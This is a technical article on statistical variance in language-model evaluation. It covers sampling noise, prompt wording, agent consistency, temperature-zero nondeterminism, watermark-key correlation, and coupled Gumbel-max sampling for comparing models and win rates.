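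Raising the temperature shifts variance from data variance to prediction variance. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, data variance was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction variance was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a score easier to reproduce without making it a better estimate of how the model would do on other questions.

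Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical levels of run-to-run variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These figures assume the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. By Wang's argument, those runs can establish an improvement on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but a claim about similar tasks outside the benchmark also has to allow for data variance.

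An evaluator can divide the prediction variance by the number of questions to get the variance of a whole run's score only if each question gets its own random draw. A training seed and the fault in system B each affect all the questions together. Wang estimates sampling noise from the variation within each question, because estimates based on whole-run scores are much less precise (their variance was about 500 times as large in an example with 100 questions and five runs). But only the whole-run scores show the full effect of a shared draw, so checking both is worthwhile.

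In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one setup with the model Qwen3-32B solved an average of 23.9 percent of 500 tasks over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the tasks succeeded independently, each with that probability, the standard deviation would be 1.9 points, and differences in difficulty between tasks would make it smaller. The observed spread therefore gives no sign that a random draw shared by all the tasks in a run has a large effect on the run's score.

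### Separating the wording of a prompt from sampling

Foster's even splits came from averaging over prompts that each had a nearly fixed answer, so an evaluator also needs to know how much of the variation comes from how the prompt is worded. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt.

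| Source of variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated sampling with the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Most of the remainder comes from models responding differently to particular prompts. Some of the ten prompts only added spelling mistakes or rephrased the request, but others told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid obvious ideas, so the effect of prompts on originality is not purely an effect of wording.

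In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested only changes that preserve a question's meaning, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. These changes account for up to half of the variation in a model's correctness. However, the researchers ran each version only once, so an answer that changed by chance also counts as an effect of the wording. They therefore treat their figure as an upper bound.

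Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses repeated calls to separate these sources and works out where extra samples would help most. Leaving out the terms for interactions, the variance of an average over *N* questions, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repeats is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVMR}$$

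Each source shrinks only as the number of its own levels grows, which generalizes the rule about spreading samples. Repeating identical calls reduces only the last term, which is usually small already because *N* also divides it.

The largest source of variance differs between benchmarks. On AILuminate, a safety test in which language models judge the responses, the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the judging prompt for less than 0.5 percent. Using three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with no judge, differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance. For the same number of calls, asking each question three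 times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using most calls for new questions.

These results concern the precision of an average. To find out whether a particular user will get the same answer tomorrow, an evaluator has to repeat identical calls.

### How consistent agents are from run to run

Several 2026 studies repeat identical calls, and all find considerable variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent setups on 108 long professional tasks, with five runs per task. Depending on the setup, 18 to 46 percent of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. The study excluded runs that ended because the sandbox crashed or credit ran out. Excluding them makes sense for judging the agent, but it understates the variation customers will see if the same problems occur in service.

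Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general assistant tasks. They measured consistency over *T* tasks as

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where *p̂*ₜ is the observed success rate on task *t*. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both sets of tasks.

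An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score on this index. Even an agent whose success on each run is a fair coin flip averages 0.2 with five runs, because chance alone produces some lopsided results. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The index itself may explain part of the pattern, since a weak model can score well by failing consistently.

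Another index, the intraclass correlation, can sometimes be used to measure stochasticity. It is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, and it equals the correlation ρ between two runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, the source of the general assistant tasks above. Running 165 tasks five times each produces 825 results. For estimating performance on new tasks of the same kind, these are equivalent to about 370 independent results if the correlation is 0.304 and about 200 if it is 0.774.

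The same paper recommends trusting an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation also rises, at least when deciding whether to replace part of an agent system. This seems too strict. If an agent's chance of success rises from 50 to 90 percent on every task, the improvement is real, but the intraclass correlation is zero both before and after.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, instead of using a single index. The labels depend on the number of runs. A task with a 90 percent chance of success on each run will be labeled as solved in every run 59 percent of the time with five runs, but only 12 percent of the time with twenty.

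### Outputs that vary at temperature zero

In theory, a model at temperature zero follows a pure plan, so repeated runs should be identical if the environment responds in the same way. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, however, one DeepSWE setup at temperature zero scored between 18.2 and 21.4 percent over ten runs. Across the setups they tested, the spread between runs was no smaller at temperature zero than at the usual temperature.

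Part of the cause is that scores shift slightly on shared hardware. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum, and a server's order may depend on how it groups requests. This matters only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but then it can decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first continuation led to a search of a single file and a patch in the wrong place, while the second led to a wider search and a correct patch. Temperature zero delays such splits but doesn't prevent them. For one DeepSWE setup, it moved the median position of the first difference from token 5 to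 token 56, which is still very early in a long run.

Temperature zero can also reduce performance. The same DeepSWE setup solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at zero, although Devstral 2 did about equally well at zero and at its usual setting. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to make a test repeatable may measure a worse policy than the one customers use, and still not get repeatable results.

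If server conditions affect the choice between nearly tied tokens, outputs from requests that run together may be correlated, because the requests may share some of those conditions. No study cited here measures this correlation. Spreading repeated runs over different times and machines is a simple precaution.

### A watermark key as a hidden draw

Some providers watermark the text their models produce so that they can recognize it later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind system that changes only how the sampler picks tokens, not how the model is trained. Such watermarks typically use a secret key and the most recent words to compute numbers that influence the choice of the next token. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and test whether a text fits them more closely than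 chance would likely explain.

A watermark is undistorted for single outputs if, averaged over all possible keys, every text has the same probability as it would without the watermark. It is undistorted for several outputs if the same is true of every combination of texts. The first property doesn't guarantee the second, because a provider that keeps one key uses it for every output.

In a simplified scheme, a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". The key and the prompt determine a random mark of 0 or 1 for each word. The sampler draws two candidate answers from the model and keeps the one with the higher mark, or picks one at random if the marks are equal. If "yes" has the higher mark, the answer is "yes" unless both candidates are "no", so the probability of "yes" is ¾. That probability is ¼ if "no" has the higher mark and ½ if the marks are equal.

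Averaged over keys, "yes" still has probability ½, so the distribution of a single answer is unchanged. But two answers to the same prompt under the same key agree 56 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 1,000 repetitions, the share of "yes" will be close to 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on the key. The key acts as de Finetti's hidden draw and gives the answers a correlation of 1/8, so even unlimited repetitions under one key estimate the average probability of "yes" no more precisely than eight independent answers would.

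Most users would never notice the correlation, because different conversations contain different words, from which the key produces different marks. It matters to someone who asks one question many times, for example to simulate an opinion survey or to test whether an agent can randomize. They could mistake a preference created by the key for a preference of the model. Using a new key for each output would remove the correlation, but the detector would have to find the right key among all the keys in use.

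Nature Asia reports that an assessment of nearly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini found no sign that SynthID-Text's "non-distortionary" mode reduced quality. This is good evidence about the average response, but it doesn't show whether responses that share a key are correlated, since correlation can leave every average unchanged.

### What to report

An evaluator who publishes results for a randomized system should give readers enough information to work out which outputs share a draw:

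1. List the points at which chance enters, from the training run to the individual token, including any watermark key or server condition that several outputs may share.
2. Give the number of samples at each level. "40 deployments, 5 wordings for each and 10 outputs per wording" is much more informative than "2,000 outputs".
3. Record the seeds and the temperature, and state whether each output had its own seed. Reusing a seed can make outputs agree even when the model would normally vary. (Sharing seeds across two models is a separate technique for comparing them.)
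4. Choose the score over several tries to fit the use, and fix the number of tries before looking at the results.

| How people will use the system | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Each user gets one answer | Average success on a single try |
| A reliable test can pick out a success, and failed tries do no harm | pass@k, with *k* as the number of tries the operator will pay for |
| No test exists, but a program can tell when two answers agree | Accuracy of the most common answer among *k* |
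| The same task recurs and has to succeed every time | pass^k, with *k* as the number of repetitions expected |
| One failure would be a disaster | Chance of no failure over the expected period of use, calculated separately for faults that belong to a deployment |

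## Comparing two models with independent or shared random draws

An evaluator who compares two models can give each its own random numbers or run both on the same ones. Her choice affects which answers are paired, but not how often either model gives a particular answer. Both designs lead to the same average scores, though sharing random numbers often requires fewer samples. But if she uses win rates, the two designs can rank three models differently, no matter how much data she collects.

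Realization equivalence doesn't settle which design to use, because it assumes that each agent's draws are independent of everyone else's.

### The Gumbel-max sampler

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, share random numbers through a method called the Gumbel-max sampler. To choose a token, the sampler takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a separate random number to each, and picks the token with the highest total:

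$$t=\arg\max_v\,\bigl[\ln p(v)+g_v\bigr],\qquad g_v=-\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

Here *u*ᵥ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The transformation gives *g*ᵥ a Gumbel distribution, so each token *v* is selected with probability exactly *p(v)*.

Suppose Model A answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and Model B with probability 0.7, and both otherwise answer "no". If the random numbers are −0.20 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", the totals are

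| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.51 − 0.20 = −0.71 | −0.36 − 0.20 = −0.56 |
| "No" | −0.92 + 0.40 = −0.52 | −1.20 + 0.40 = −0.80 |
| Answer | No | Yes |

Each model's answer depends only on the gap between the two random numbers, meaning the number for "no" minus the number for "yes". Model A answers "yes" if the gap is below ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and Model B answers "yes" if it is below ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The gap between two Gumbel numbers is below *x* with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which is 0.6 at the first threshold and 0.7 at the second, so both models say "yes" as often as they should. They disagree only when the gap falls between the thresholds.

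| Answers | Independent draws | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| A "yes", B "no" | 0.18 | 0 |
| A "no", B "yes" | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Both "no" | 0.12 | 0.3 |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library, already works this way, so an evaluator only has to run both models with the same seed. In a longer answer, the models share a different set of random numbers at each position. Once they choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and the shared numbers link their later choices less closely.

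### Average scores

Suppose "yes" is correct and earns one point. Model B's average is 0.1 points higher in both designs, because each average depends only on that model's own answers. What changes is the variance. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' scores on the same question *q*, and *D* is the difference between them, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{independent}}(D)=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}}(D)+2\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R_A,R_B\mid q)\bigr]$$

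The last term is positive if the same random numbers tend to make both models right or both wrong. In the example, the covariance is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18, so sharing the draws reduces the variance from 0.45 to 0.09. The evaluator then needs a fifth as many samples for the same precision. Both designs already benefit from asking both models the same questions, and this gain is additional.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how many samples shared draws save on multiple-choice questions about college computer science. When they compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, shared draws required 40 percent fewer samples than independent draws to reach an error of about 0.034 in the estimated difference. For more similar models, the reduction was as high as 75 percent. But for many pairs it was small. In the Qwen family, shared draws saved at least a tenth of the samples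 for about 40 percent of pairs on these questions, compared with 61 percent on school mathematics problems and 32 percent on programming problems.

They prove that sharing helps with one-token answers if the models are similar enough. A formula in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) implies a stronger result. If only one token is correct and the models choose it with probabilities *a* and *b*, then with shared draws

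$$P(\text{both correct})\ge\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

This is greater than *ab*, the probability with independent draws, unless one of the models is always right or always wrong. Sharing draws therefore reduces the variance for such answers even if the models are very different, though perhaps not by much. It may not reduce the variance for longer answers, because a token that leads one model toward the right answer may lead the other away from it.

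Later studies also reduced the number of samples needed. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared a small Qwen model with three versions of it saved during further training. Sharing Gumbel draws reduced the standard error to between 83 and 88 percent of its value with independent draws, so 23 to 32 percent fewer samples would give the same precision. Another method, in which the original model writes a complete answer and the updated model reuses it as often as its own probabilities allow, reduced the standard error to between 72 and 77 percent.

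Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, compared pairs of rules for excluding unlikely tokens, applied to the same model. Most such rules keep only the top of the model's ranked list of tokens, so the looser rule keeps every token that the stricter one does. The stricter rule needs a new draw only when the looser rule picks a token that the stricter one excludes. Sharing draws in this way reduced the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 compared with using separate draws on the same questions. The largest reduction came from a pair of rules whose answers diverged within 256 tokens in 73 percent of cases, so sharing draws can help even when most answers diverge.

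### Win rates with two possible answers

Many leaderboards rank models by how often a judge prefers their answers to another model's. Suppose a prompt has one better and one worse answer. The stronger model gives the better answer with probability *s*, and the weaker model with probability *w*.

With independent draws, the stronger model wins if it gives the better answer and the weaker model gives the worse one, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *w*). The weaker model wins with probability *w*(1 − *s*).

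With shared draws, both models give the better answer if the gap between the random numbers is below the weaker model's threshold, and both give the worse answer if it is above the stronger model's, so they tie in either case. If the gap falls between the thresholds, only the stronger model gives the better answer. The stronger model therefore wins with probability *s* − *w* and never loses.

| | Independent draws | Shared draws |
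|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wins | *s*(1 − *w*) | *s* − *w* |
| Weaker model wins | *w*(1 − *s*) | 0 |
| Stronger model's lead | *s* − *w* | *s* − *w* |

Independent draws therefore add *w*(1 − *s*) to both models' win rates. This can't change the order of two models, but it can change the order of three or more ranked by average win rate, because the amount added differs from pair to pair.

### A ranking that changes with the design

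Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common prompts. The probabilities of giving the better answer are

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Easy prompt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

Each model faces two opponents on two prompts, so its average win rate is the sum of four probabilities divided by four.

| | Wins on the hard prompt | Wins on the easy prompt | Average win rate |
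|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent draws** | | | |
| Model 1 | 0.4 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.408 | 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.11 = 0.21 | 0.1545 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.528 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 | 0.15675 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.56 | 0.89 × 0 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.089 | 0.16225 |
| **Shared draws** | | | |
| Model 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.1 + 0.11 = 0.21 | 0.0525 |
| Model 2 | 0.08 + 0 = 0.08 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.0225 |
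| Model 3 | 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.03 |

Model 3 ranks first and Model 1 last with independent draws, but Model 1 ranks first with shared draws. The rankings are based on exact probabilities, so more data would not remove the disagreement.

This happens because Model 1 has a perfect record on the easy prompt, so its comparisons there have the same results in both designs. When Models 2 and 3 are compared with each other on that prompt, independent draws add 0.089 to each one's wins. Both models also gain slightly more than Model 1 on the hard prompt. Model 1 therefore drops to last place, although it gives the better answer most often (an average of 70 percent of the time, versus 69 percent for Model 2 and 69.5 percent for Model 3).

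The reversal also depends on giving no credit for ties. Independent draws turn some ties into wins, equally often for each side. If a tie counts as half a win, this doesn't change the scores. Models 1, 2 and 3 then score 0.50375, 0.49625 and 0.5 in both designs, so Model 1 comes first in both.

### An experiment with 500 chat questions

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared six Llama models on 500 questions that people had put to chatbots, using ten seeds per question. GPT-4o judged the responses and could declare a tie. Three of the models were copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, compressed by storing its parameters less precisely.

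| Model | Win rate, independent draws | Rank | Win rate, shared draws | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 38.6% | 1 | 36.7% | 1 |
| 8B, 8-bit copy | 38.3% | 1 | 35.6% | 2 |
| 8B, 4-bit copy (bnb) | 34.6% | 3 | 33.4% | 3 |
| 8B, 4-bit copy (AWQ) | 33.1% | 4 | 31.6% | 4 |
| 3B | 28.3% | 5 | 27.9% | 5 |
| 1B | 16.6% | 6 | 16.5% | 6 |

The original 8B model and its 8-bit copy were statistically tied for first place with independent draws, but the original ranked first alone with shared draws. In line with the two-answer formulas, sharing draws lowered win rates most for similar models, and the judge declared 24 percent more ties between the original and the 8-bit copy.

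The reported margins of error, about 0.2 points, seem too narrow to include the uncertainty from sampling questions. If a model's win rate varied between questions with a standard deviation of only 10 points, sampling 500 questions would alone give a margin of about 0.9 points. The broken tie is therefore better evidence about these 500 questions than about chat questions in general.

Sharing draws also broke ties in the other two families, but it ranked Qwen2.5-7B below its compressed 8-bit copy and a Mistral model below both its 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Compression is unlikely to improve a model, which is another reason to be cautious about such small differences. No two models swapped places in any of the three families if independent draws had clearly separated them, so the reversal remains a theoretical example.

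### Which win rate to use

Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that an apparent advantage in existing evaluations may reflect the randomness of generation instead of a real difference between models. For example, if a model is compared with an identical copy of itself and each gives the better of two answers half the time, independent draws produce a winner in half of all comparisons. Shared draws make every comparison a tie, so a developer who wants to know what an update changed has good reason to prefer them.

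But people who use two separate services get independent draws. If someone asks both services the same question and wants to know how often the first will give the better answer, the independent win rate is the correct figure. It includes the random variation that users will experience, and with enough data, two identical models will win about equally often.

The shared win rate also depends on how the evaluator shares the randomness. Suppose Model A gives a poor or a fair answer with equal probability, and Model B gives a fair or a good one with equal probability. Each answer is a single token. Model A can never win, but Model B's win rate varies widely:

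| How the models draw | Model B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 75% | 25% |
| Shared Gumbel numbers | 67% | 33% |
| One shared number on a line, tokens in the order poor, fair, good | 100% | 0% |
| One shared number on a line, tokens in the order fair, poor, good | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows use the sampler that lays token probabilities end to end. Reordering the tokens alone cuts Model B's win rate from 100 to 50 percent, although the distribution of each model's answers doesn't change. Counting ties as half a win no longer gives the same result under both designs, because there are now three grades of answer.

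The Gumbel-max sampler doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, but it is only one of several ways to share random numbers between models. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives a case in which two models agree with probability 2/3 under Gumbel sampling and 7/12 under another method.

Zhang and colleagues show that the choice between independent and shared draws can determine which model wins. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and two models each give the three answers equally often. The first model wins every time under one pairing of their answers and loses every time under the reverse pairing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such comparisons need an explicit rule for how the outputs are drawn jointly.

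Independent draws are therefore the better default for a public leaderboard, because the resulting win rate describes something users can experience and doesn't depend on the sampler's internal details. An evaluator who publishes a win rate from shared draws should name the sampler and report ties.

### Practical limits

Sharing Gumbel numbers requires a common vocabulary, so that each number is assigned to the same token in both models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies into models that write one character at a time, but the conversion relies on approximations that might change which model performs better. The evaluator also needs access to the token probabilities, which companies rarely provide in full for commercial models. Sharing doesn't apply at temperature zero, because the models make no random draws.

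When the models are very different, most of the benefit of sharing draws disappears, and the two designs give nearly the same results. An evaluator who tests agents may still be able to share random events in the environment. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) did this in an economic simulation and found that it reduced variance when outcomes under the same seed were positively correlated.

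The follow-up studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Khanbayov and Kurban test how much sharing draws saves when comparing average scores. Neither repeats the experiment on win rates, so the evidence that sharing draws affects rankings in practice still comes from one research group, one set of questions and one judge.

An evaluator who shares seeds between models should still use a new seed for each question and each repetition. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) used the same seed for every question in a pass through a benchmark and found that the model's errors on different questions were correlated. The correlation did not appear in twelve runs that used a separate seed for each answer. Reusing a seed across questions doesn't change the expected score, but the answers are no longer independent.
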